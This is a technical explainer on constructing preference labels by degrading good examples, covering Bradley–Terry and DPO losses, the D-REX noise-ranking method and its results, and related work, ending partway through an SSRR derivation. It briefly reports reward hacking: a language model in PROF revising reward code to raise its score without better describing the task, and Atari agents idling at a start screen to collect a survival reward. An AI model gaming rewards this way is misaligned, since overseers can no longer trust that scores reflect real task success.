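# Preference labels made by degrading good examples, and what they assume

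## Labels that come from how a pair was made

Preference training teaches a machine-learning model from pairs of behaviours in which one is labelled as better. The behaviours may be a robot's movements, a played game or a language model's written answers. Usually a person or another model compares the two and supplies the label. A designer can also take a good behaviour, damage a copy of it, and label the original as better without comparing the two.

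Suppose a train leaves at 14:10, the ride takes 95 minutes, the walk from the station takes another 20, and the question is when the traveller arrives. A correct answer converts 95 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train gets in at 15:45 and the traveller arrives at 16:05. Changing the first step to "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes" and working out the rest from there gives a second answer, in which the train gets in at 15:35 and the traveller arrives at 15:55. Whoever made that change knows, without comparing the two answers, that the second is worse and which step made it wrong.

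Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, automate this for chains of logical inference. Their program starts from a correct chain, puts an error into one step, and recomputes every later step as if the error were true. The altered step might still follow from the earlier steps, so a symbolic prover (software that tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises) checks it, and the program discards the pair if it does. Structural errors, such as a rule applied backwards, are checked separately. Both chains are then translated into ordinary language with the same names and background, so that they differ in little besides their reasoning. Chi and Wang use the resulting pairs to train process reward models, which score an answer step by step.

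The label on such a pair is a constructed label, which follows from how the pair was made, without anyone comparing its two members. A judged label comes from a person or a model that compared them. In both cases, the better member is called "chosen" and the worse one "rejected".

### How pairs train a model

Good examples can train a model without any pairs. A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour that the designer considers good, such as a written answer or a robot's trajectory (the situations it met and the actions it took). Behavioural cloning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its next action, to copy the demonstrations. It adjusts the policy π to maximise the product of π(a | s) over all the recorded actions, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action a in situation s.

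Imitation typically does no better than the demonstrator, as Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Demonstrations also don't fully determine the goal. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. A pair in which one behaviour is strictly better rules that reward out.

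A reward model turns pairs into scores. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training method from the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a positive strength and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r gives

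P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability.

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, each pair contributes the loss

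L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label. The loss is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points and 3.05 when it trails by three. For trajectories, Brown and colleagues use the same loss and take the score to be the sum of the predicted rewards along the way.

The Bradley–Terry model describes a fallible judge, so constructed labels fit it awkwardly. If judges split 60 to 40 over a pair, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.4, which reflects how close the pair was. Constructed labels always mark the original as better, so the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, whether the damage was slight or severe. The formula also has no term for quality, so any property that reliably separates chosen from rejected members will lower the loss.

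The reward model then steers reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim as

maximise E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the answers that the model π writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the model before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π writes, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model's accuracy is a concern with manufactured pairs because most of what a model writes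 during training is neither a polished demonstration nor a deliberately spoiled one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same aim without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's probability under π₀, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the reward gives

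r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ).

The loss depends on how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, minus the same increase for the rejected answer. It falls as this difference grows. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on its updates.

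### The degradation operator

A degradation is any procedure that turns a good example, or the process that produces it, into a worse one. Write it as an operator D that acts on a good example y. The constructed label is then the claim

y ≻ D(y),

where ≻ means "is better than". KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, states the idea in nearly this form, though for testing AI judges and not for training. The label is valid, KC writes, provided that the perturbation strictly lowers quality. Everything hangs on that condition. KC's own procedures cut off the closing sentences of an answer, reorder sentences, alter numbers, delete names or pad the text with repeats, and KC regards them as conservative enough to guarantee damage. Mostly they should be. But a list of independent tips survives reordering, and an answer whose last paragraph repeats its first is better off without it.

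Many degradations have an adjustable strength. If D(y, s) is the example y damaged at strength s, a designer who assumes that greater strength makes the example worse can rank y ≻ D(y, 0.3) ≻ D(y, 0.6) and get three preference pairs from one example.

The operator can also damage the process that writes the answers. If G is a process that writes good answers and G′ is the same process after damage, the label is G(x) ≻ G′(x). Neither answer is an edit of the other, and they may differ in many ways the designer didn't intend.

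Judged labels cost more than constructed ones, at least when people do the judging. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30, an estimate based on crowdwork costs published in 2022. It puts the cost of a pair that one model writes and another judges at one to two cents. Lambert's figures for 2026 are one dollar to more than ten dollars for a human label and less than a cent for an AI label. A constructed label adds nothing to the cost of making the pair. Shuffling sentences is practically free, and having a model write a flawed version takes one call, though the designer still needs a stock of good examples. Constructed labels save a lot compared with human labelling but now save only a cent or so per pair compared with AI judges, so the case for them rests mainly on the errors they avoid.

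Human judges often disagree. Two members of Banerjee's team labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks and agreed on 80% of them for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries, where chance would give about 50%. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this disagreement is not noise around a true preference. They say that some annotators have no preference and answer anyway, while others form one on the spot, influenced by wording or the order of presentation. Annotators also interpret "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. AI judges err more consistently. KC lists biases towards whichever answer comes first, longer answers and answers from the judge's own model family. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference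 data has low noise and high bias.

Errors in constructed labels are even more systematic than errors in AI labels, because no annotator is there to make occasional mistakes. If D fails to make some class of examples worse, it fails across the whole class, and collecting more pairs of that class will not average out the error. Ghafouri and colleagues also grant that people probably judge well when the quality gap, the difference in quality between the two members of a pair, is obvious. Damage heavy enough to make a constructed label safe tends to produce such pairs, so constructed labels tend to be safest where human labels are probably reliable too.

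### What a designer can degrade

The damage can be introduced at several points. With a robot or a game-playing agent, the natural place is the actions. Brown and colleagues add random noise to a cloned policy and rank the resulting trajectories by how much noise was added. With text or images, it is often simplest to damage the finished example, as in the train journey or KC's cuts and shuffles.

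The difference between the two answers can also come from the prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has one model answer first under a prompt that encourages a quality such as harmlessness, then under a prompt that encourages its opposite. It marks the first answer as chosen without scoring either. Lambert gives a milder example, in which the request is for a short poem about a goldfish with each sentence starting with the letter g. The model writes the chosen poem from the full request and the rejected poem from a version without the letter condition, and the stored pair shows the full request for both.

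A designer can also keep the prompt the same and weaken the model that writes the rejected answer. According to Lambert, the developers of the language models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one of the same family with 0.6 billion. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) uses a single model. It keeps a correct mathematical solution up to a certain step, then has the model continue at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random and errors more likely.

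Finally, the degradation can target one chosen attribute, by any method. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) does this for medical text. It gives GPT-4o a good answer and one of twelve error types, which include factual inaccuracy, logical flaws, over-verbosity and spelling errors, and GPT-4o writes a marginally wrong version. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) does the same for pictures of people. The chosen image is a generated one that people have verified, and the rejected image has local damage to the anatomy.

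### Five assumptions

A constructed label is only as good as the designer's beliefs about the procedure. Five of them matter.

The order assumption is that degrading an example makes it worse, and that degrading it more makes it worse still. This fails when someone shuffles the lines of a shopping list, because the list is still just as useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a manual check in which the corruption procedure was less effective on creative writing than on mathematics and code. One would expect this, because an odd turn may improve a story in a way that an error can't improve a calculation.

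The relevance assumption is that the degradation lowers the quality the designer cares about. A degradation can reliably make examples worse without doing this. For example, if a designer wants honest answers but makes the rejected ones by adding spelling mistakes, the model will learn to spell well rather than to answer honestly.

The isolation assumption is that nothing else the learner can detect changes along with the intended quality. If every rejected answer is a truncated copy, a reward model can get every label right by measuring length, and it will then reward long-windedness. Length here is an artifact, a detectable trace of how the pair was made that predicts the label but has nothing to do with quality. Yang and colleagues guard against artifacts by keeping their two prompts as similar as possible on the surface, with only one word different ("harmless" or "harmful"). This controls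 the model's outputs only indirectly, through its input.

The coverage assumption is that the manufactured flaws resemble those the trained model will encounter or make. Training on planted arithmetic errors does little for a model whose actual problem is inventing sources. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their own error templates may not cover the mistakes language models make in open-ended reasoning.

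The starting-point assumption is that the original is good enough, on the dimensions that matter, to count as the better member of the pair. It need not be perfect, since a preference label is relative, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer in ordinary preference data is often not correct. The assumption fails if, for example, a stored answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and a procedure that deletes sentences at random removes the recommendation. The rejected answer is then safer than the chosen one, and training will push the model towards recommending the dose.

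## Ranking trajectories by the noise injected into them

A mediocre demonstration can still be the preferred member of a pair if the designer knows how to make it worse. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019 for simulated robots and Atari games, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then adds different amounts of noise to it. The method ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noise, fits a reward to that ranking, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new agent on the reward. The new agent can outperform the demonstrator, although no one has scored or compared any behaviour.

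### The D-REX procedure

The input is a few recorded trajectories without rankings or scores. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on them that usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average.

The method then degrades the clone's play by adding noise. At noise level ε, the agent takes the clone's action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. The random draw can also pick the clone's action, so in a game with |A| possible actions, that action has total probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|. The agent always takes the clone's action at ε = 0 and plays at random at ε = 1.

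The noise enters while the policy is running, not after the trajectory has been recorded. A random action can put a simulated runner off balance, and the clone then has to act from a position that may not appear in any demonstration, so one bad action can lead to several more. Every rollout (a trajectory made by running a policy) is also possible in the environment, whereas a recording with randomly altered numbers might not be.

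D-REX runs the noisy clone several times at each noise level. For Atari, Brown and colleagues used five levels (1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02) with 20 rollouts each. For the robots, which they simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, they used 20 levels with five rollouts each. Both designs give 100 trajectories. The label is

τ_i ≺ τ_j whenever ε_i > ε_j,

where τ_i and τ_j are trajectories, ε_i and ε_j are their noise levels, and ≺ means "is worse than". Two trajectories from the same level get no label. The Atari design yields 4,000 ordered pairs of trajectories from ten demonstrations.

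The method for turning rankings into a reward comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) for demonstrations that someone has already ranked. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains it on the total rewards of each pair of trajectories. Features that are common in clean rollouts and rare in noisy ones increase the learned reward, and features that are equally common at every noise level do not contribute to it.

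Both methods train mostly on short clips cut from the trajectories, which gives far more training examples. Each clip takes the label of the trajectory it came from, so some labels are false, because a good trajectory has bad moments. For each Atari game, D-REX used 40,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 200 frames long. In the games, the clip from the better trajectory also has to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one, so that the opening of a good game is never compared with the late stages of a bad one. This favours rewards that rise as the game goes on. Brown and colleagues also masked the score and the number of lives on the screen, because the network could otherwise have used them to tell good play from bad.

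The loss uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore imply the same reward relations as 0%, 1% and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise should behave almost exactly like one with no noise.

Finally, PPO trains an agent on the learned reward, without using the true score, for a million time steps in the robot tasks and 50 million frames in the games.

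Brown and colleagues support the ranking rule with a simplified calculation. Suppose every situation has one best action, and the clone picks it with probability β. If there are many possible actions, a random draw almost never finds the best one, so the probability of a mistake at each step is

1 − β(1 − ε).

A clone that is right 80% of the time makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 steps without noise, 600 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. Over a long trajectory, the actual count stays close to these averages. With only a few actions, noise still adds mistakes as long as the clone's probability of being right, β, is above the chance level of 1/|A|.

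The calculation counts mistakes, not lost reward. It also treats the situations as independent and all mistakes as equally bad, although one wrong step at a cliff edge does more harm than a hundred on open ground. Brown and colleagues give a bound for mistakes that compound, but it is an upper limit on the loss and can rise even if the loss doesn't. Their measurements are better evidence. On two robots and seven games, the clone's average score fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play.

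### Why a ranking could let a learner beat its demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. The demonstrator's mistakes then become part of the goal. A ranking of trajectories can instead lead to a reward that favours behaviour better than any demonstrated. For example, if a run of nine metres ranks above one of five, and five above two, a reward for distance explains the order and would also rank twelve metres above nine, even if no demonstrator ran twelve.

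Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this to work. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π collects under the true reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, w · φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let e be its largest error in any situation. The trained agent is certain to beat the average demonstration if

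J(π*) − J(D) > ‖Φ* − Φ̂‖∞ + 2e / (1 − γ).

The left side is how far the demonstrations D fall short of the best possible policy π*. On the right, Φ* and Φ̂ are the discounted feature totals of the best policy and of the trained agent, and the double bars denote the largest difference in any one feature. The last term covers the worst case, in which the learned reward is too low by e everywhere the best policy goes and too high by e everywhere the agent goes. These errors add up to 2e per step over an effective 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 per situation makes this term 2.

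The room for improvement therefore shrinks as the demonstrator gets better, and hardly any is left when it is nearly perfect. No one can check the condition without knowing the true reward. The condition doesn't mention rankings, but they matter because they can make e smaller.

In one of the paper's examples, three actions lead to three different states, and an expert always picks the best one. A reward of 1 for the best state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choices perfectly, even if one of those two is far worse than the other. The mistake of scoring them equally doesn't show until the environment changes and the best state is out of reach. A ranking of all three states would have revealed it.

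Comparisons also have a geometric meaning. If trajectory τ_j is better than τ_i, the true weights must satisfy

w · (Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0,

where Φ_i and Φ_j are the feature totals of the two trajectories. Think of each possible set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The comparison draws a flat boundary through the origin and throws away everything on one side, which leaves a half-space. Several comparisons leave the region where their half-spaces overlap. Brown and colleagues call the volume of the surviving region the reward ambiguity.

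Suppose a racing game has two features, laps and crashes, and three laps with one crash beat one lap with two crashes. This requires 2 · w(laps) − w(crashes) > 0, which removes half of all possible directions for the weights. Suppose also that two laps without a crash beat three laps with three crashes. The two comparisons together leave about 27% of the directions, and in all of them crashes have a negative weight. A third comparison, that five laps with one crash beat one lap with three crashes, is also true but rules out no more directions. Its difference is four more laps and two fewer crashes, exactly twice the difference in the first comparison, so it gives the same boundary.

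A complete ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, because the ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the rest. Brown and colleagues also show that each random, correct comparison halves the remaining ambiguity, so k comparisons leave 1/2^k of it. Seven comparisons would remove 99% of the ambiguity, and ten would remove 99.9%.

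This rate is too optimistic because it assumes that every comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards. The first comparison does, but the remaining rewards become more and more similar to the true reward, so they rank most pairs the same way it does. With two features and boundaries in uniformly random directions, the average share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so ten comparisons leave 9% rather than the 0.1% that repeated halving would give.

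The result also requires comparisons that are correct and varied, and adding noise does not guarantee either. A lucky rollout at ε = 0.5 can beat an unlucky one at ε = 0.25, and the false label then counts against the true weights. Variety is the harder problem, because a noisier driver will usually complete fewer laps and crash more. Nearly every pair therefore resembles the first comparison in the racing example, and few resemble the second, in which a slow, careful drive beats a fast, reckless one. Any reward that favours laps and penalises crashes fits such data, however small the penalty, so an agent trained on it might accept many crashes for one extra lap. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that random comparisons under the true reward are not available in practice, and offer noise as a substitute that produces a wide variety of trajectories.

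*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a one-step decision problem and a finite dataset for which every reward that minimizes the T-REX loss is wrong by at least a fixed amount. The paper extends this result to D-REX, which uses the same loss. A good fit to the ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward, though the example doesn't show how often noisy rollouts would produce such a dataset.

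### Results in simulated robots and Atari games

T-REX shows how well the loss works when the rankings are correct. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 trajectories from successive stages of an agent's training and ranked them by their real scores. The agents trained on the resulting rewards beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout they scored 221.3, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero they scored 0, compared with 13,235.

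The T-REX paper also tested wrong labels, which matter more for D-REX. On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. But Brown and colleagues made these errors by swapping neighbours in the sorted list, so the two trajectories in most wrong pairs were probably close in quality. Ranking by injected noise can produce worse errors, such as ranking a whole type of behaviour the wrong way round. With labels from crowdworkers, who matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs depending on the game, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

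In another experiment, they ranked trajectories without a judge, using the order in which the learning agent had produced them and assuming that later attempts are better. The results on three robot tasks were mostly comparable to those with true rankings. These labels were already constructed, but they require a recording of a person or agent learning the task, while D-REX needs only the finished demonstrations.

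For the D-REX demonstrations, Brown and colleagues chose partly trained PPO agents that were clearly better than random but well below the level that PPO reaches with full training, which left plenty of room to improve. They used one 1,000-step trajectory for cloning in each robot task and ten trajectories in each Atari game. They compared D-REX with plain cloning and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

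| Task | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1167.9 | 943.8 | 2700.2 | 2072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 29.75 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,013.75 | 737.5 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
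| Space Invaders | 930 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The clearest case is HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where cloning and GAIL both scored lower than the demonstrator and D-REX scored about five times as much. The gains in Seaquest and Space Invaders are modest. The huge Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game.

D-REX did less well on Hopper than it appears. GAIL scored higher there without any ranking, and D-REX's results had a standard deviation of 1,574 around a mean of 2,072, so some rollouts must have gone badly. D-REX failed on Pong, where its agent did worse than both the clone whose noisy rollouts had supplied its training data and an agent rewarded simply for staying in the game.

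Each score for a learning method is the best of three training runs with different random seeds, averaged over 20 rollouts. A typical D-REX run may therefore do worse than the table shows. This is a limitation because D-REX is meant for people who can't measure the true score, and they couldn't tell which of three agents was the best.

Brown and colleagues compared the worst rollouts as well as the averages. In six of the seven games, the worst D-REX rollout scored higher than the worst demonstration. In Enduro, a driving game, it scored 152 against 37. The exception was Pong, where it scored −21 against −5.

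They also tested the learned reward separately from the agent by applying it to trajectories from agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator. Its predictions correlated fairly strongly with the true scores in most tasks, so in those tasks the reward often generalized to better play than any in its training data.

It is hard to say how much D-REX loses by using noise instead of true rankings. T-REX scored higher in Breakout and Enduro from weaker demonstrations, while D-REX scored higher in Beam Rider from stronger ones. These comparisons are only suggestive because the two papers used different demonstrations.

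### Noise as a contrast before and after D-REX

Researchers used random behaviour to infer rewards well before D-REX. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) gives each feature a weight and adjusts it according to the difference between the amount of that feature the expert accumulates and the amount expected under the current reward. It estimates the expected amount from the trajectories of a random policy, counting a trajectory more heavily if the current reward favours it. The T-REX loss makes a similar adjustment, with the rejected trajectory in place of the random ones.

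The approach needed little data on simple problems. On a 50-by-50 grid, ten expert trajectories and ten random ones were enough to learn a reward similar to the expert's. In ball-in-a-cup, where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, a policy reached a 100% success rate in simulation after the method had used 1,000 sampled trajectories.

*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) learned cost functions for robotic grasping. According to Brown and colleagues, it used locally perturbed trajectories, whereas Boularias and colleagues had used uniformly random ones. Brown and colleagues regard both methods as special cases of D-REX with a single noise level and a reward that is linear in known features. D-REX adds a ranking across several noise levels and a neural network that learns its own features.

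*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) applied noise ranking to capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. It trained a clone on 50 games in which people chose tactics such as "attack", "guard" or "retreat", then used noise to replace the clone's choice of tactic rather than its steering. Cloning tactics gave a far better policy to degrade, which won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent, while a clone of the low-level movements from the same games won two.

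Crowley and colleagues ranked 100 rollouts at each of four noise levels, then deleted every pair in which the less noisy game had a lower score or a worse outcome. The filter removes obvious label errors, but it needs a score, which D-REX was designed to do without. The learned reward tracked gains and losses during a game much more closely than D-REX's reward did. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since both rewards were compared against the same score that filtered the training pairs. The experiments don't show that the reward produces better play. In three games on the Charles River in Boston, real boats used the cloned tactics, not a policy trained on the reward. They won one game, lost one and drew one.

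*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to choose between reward functions instead of training one. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and a program tests each on a single expert trajectory and 10,000 noisy copies of it. Half of a function's rating is the share of noisy copies that score below the expert, within a small tolerance. The other half is the share of trajectories in an existing dataset that score no higher than the expert. Over nine simulated locomotion tasks, agents trained with the selected functions had a total score of 724.8, compared with 692.4 for agents trained on the true reward.

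The test combines noise with a comparison against real data, so the total doesn't show how much the noise contributed. Sun and colleagues add noise to the recorded observations and actions without running the simulator, so the noisy copies may be physically impossible. A reward function that only penalised jerky readings could also pass the noise half of the test. The researchers leave the last step of each copy unchanged, because noise there could make a failed attempt look like a success. When the language model kept revising its code to raise the score, performance rose and then fell. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, in which the code scores better without describing the task any better.

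*ACWM-RM* (2026) uses noise as one of several ways to create actions that don't match a clip of a robot arm. The size of the noise varies from clip to clip but doesn't determine a ranking. A mild disturbance can leave the actions almost unchanged even though the clip and actions are labeled a "mismatch", so the procedure discards such pairs and tries again, up to five times.

*TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX's loss without the noise, on a fixed dataset in which some of the trajectories are already ranked. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) drops both the loss and the noise that D-REX combined, and instead infers from the data how skilled different demonstrators are. It argues that an agent trained on a fixed learned reward will reach situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the reward may be wrong, and that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains.

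## When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

D-REX labels the noisier of two rollouts as worse from their noise levels alone, so its labels are right only if noise harms the clone's performance. The algebra in the appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper is enough to show when it does. Noise makes a reasonably good clone worse on average, but it may not in particular situations, and D-REX needed several practical adjustments to handle those exceptions.

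### The chance of a mistake

Let β be the probability that the clone picks the best action, and suppose that exactly one of the |A| possible actions is best. At noise level ε, the agent follows the clone with probability 1 − ε and then errs with probability 1 − β. With probability ε it acts at random and errs with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. Adding the two cases gives the chance of a mistake at each step:

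p = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

For a very large |A|, this becomes the simpler formula 1 − β(1 − ε). The exact version is a straight line in ε with slope

β − 1/|A|.

Adding noise causes more mistakes only if the clone picks the right action more often than random choice would. With four actions, one of them right, the clone must be right more than 25% of the time. A clone that is right with probability β = 0.6 errs on 40% of steps without noise and 75% at full noise. With β = 0.2, the error rate falls from 80% without noise to 75% at full noise, so D-REX, which ranks less noisy rollouts higher, would rank them backwards.

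Labels are also unreliable when the clone is just above the threshold. With β = 0.3 and four actions, raising the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 adds only about 12 mistakes per 1,000 steps. The difference between two such rollouts varies by about 20 mistakes by chance, so more than a quarter of the labels would be wrong even if mistakes were all that mattered.

The derivation also assumes that β, the clone's probability of taking the best action, is the same in every situation. A clone that always takes its highest-probability action either takes the best action in a given situation or doesn't, so its β there is 1 or 0. Where β is 0, noise can only help, because it raises the chance of the best action from zero to ε/|A|.

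Brown and colleagues ran into this in most of their Atari games. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a deterministic clone may never do so. Breakout has four actions, so an agent with 2% noise will press the button by accident about once in 200 decisions, and one with 25% noise about once in 16. The noisier agent resumes play sooner and may well score more. They therefore set the lowest noise level for Atari at 0.02 rather than zero. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) describes the same problem in other environments, where a policy that always takes its most probable action can alternate between left and right forever. Sampling actions according to their probabilities let the agent break the loop and reach the goal.

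Noise also does far more harm at some moments than at others. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) gives the example of a robot that stands idle for the first two seconds. Noise during those seconds has little effect, while the same noise during a manoeuvre can ruin the run.

Suppose a run's success depends on one step with four possible actions, and the clone picks the right one without noise. The run fails 19% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 38% of the time at ε = 0.5, so the averages are in the right order. But if we pair one run from each noise level, the noisier run succeeds and the other fails in 12% of pairs, while the reverse happens in 30%. In the remaining 58%, both runs have the same outcome, but D-REX still labels the less noisy one as better.

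Brown and colleagues' bound for compounding mistakes doesn't settle the matter. They adapt it from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell on imitation learning, in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the noisy clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²(1 − β(1 − ε)).

For a run of 1,000 steps with β = 0.8, this limit rises from 200,000 without noise to 1,000,000 at full noise. But the total cost of such a run can't exceed 1,000, so the limit is consistent with any result, even a clone that gets better as noise increases.

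Differences in difficulty can hide the effect of noise. *NoisyGRPO* (2025) trains models to answer questions about images by adding noise to the image and using the noise level as a first estimate of how good the answer will be. When noise corrupted more than 30% of the steps in the image process, less noise no longer went with more correct answers in the raw data. The expected order reappeared when the researchers normalized the scores within each group of answers. They conclude that the effect of noise varies a lot with the sample and its difficulty. A designer who ranks by noise should therefore compare rollouts that start from the same situation, or at least equally hard ones.

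### What D-REX added to the noise ranking

In the Atari games, the reward learned from noise-based rankings alone often gave the agent a small positive reward for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues therefore recorded four 500-step runs per game in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below everything else, including random play.

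This label comes from the designer's knowledge that the game has to be played. It doesn't follow from the noise rule, since a player who never acts has no noise in its behaviour. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the label adds some domain knowledge, and that doing nothing might be the best policy in extremely risky settings.

In the robot tasks, D-REX discarded every pair whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made reward training more stable. The 20 levels were 0.05 apart, so this removed 85 of the 190 combinations of different levels, or 45%. It also weakened the order assumption for these tasks, since only an increase in noise of at least 0.3 has to make behaviour worse.

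For Atari, D-REX kept pairs of games with similar noise levels. Crowley and colleagues object to its rule that the clip from the better game never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one, because the learned reward then can't fall below its value at the start of a game. That does little harm in Breakout, where the score never goes down, but in capture-the-flag a team can be in a worse position than at the start.

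The paper's own method compares whole games, sampled at long intervals to save computation, and adds a second loss that pushes the reward at the end of a won game above the reward at the start of any game, and the reward at the end of a lost game below it. This correction works by giving the learner each game's result, which can't be inferred from the noise level.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether D-REX had learned anything beyond survival. Before training an agent, they passed the learned reward through a logistic function, which makes it positive at every step, so an agent can earn more just by surviving longer. For comparison, they trained other agents with the same set-up but a reward of 1 per step.

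| Game | Best demonstration | Survival bonus | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.85 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,073.75 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

Enduro and Seaquest provide the best evidence for the ranking. An agent can prolong either game indefinitely by doing nothing, so it learns nothing useful from the survival bonus, yet D-REX still beat the demonstrator in both. Space Invaders also supports the ranking.

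The other successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent trained only with a bonus for staying alive, without any ranking or demonstrations, could beat the best demonstration. D-REX scored about a third more than that agent in these games, which is a fairer measure of what the ranking added. In Pong, D-REX scored lower than the survival bonus agent.

### How much worse: SSRR

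Even a correct order leaves out how far apart two levels are. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* proves this for three noise levels. Call their total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, from least to most noise, and hold the two outer ones fixed. Only two terms of the Bradley–Terry loss involve the middle reward:

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) − log σ(r₂ − r₃).

The first term pushes r₂ down, away from r₁, and the second pushes it up, away from r₃. Setting the derivative with respect to r₂ to zero gives σ(r₂ − r₁) = σ(r₃ − r₂). The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the two differences must be equal, and

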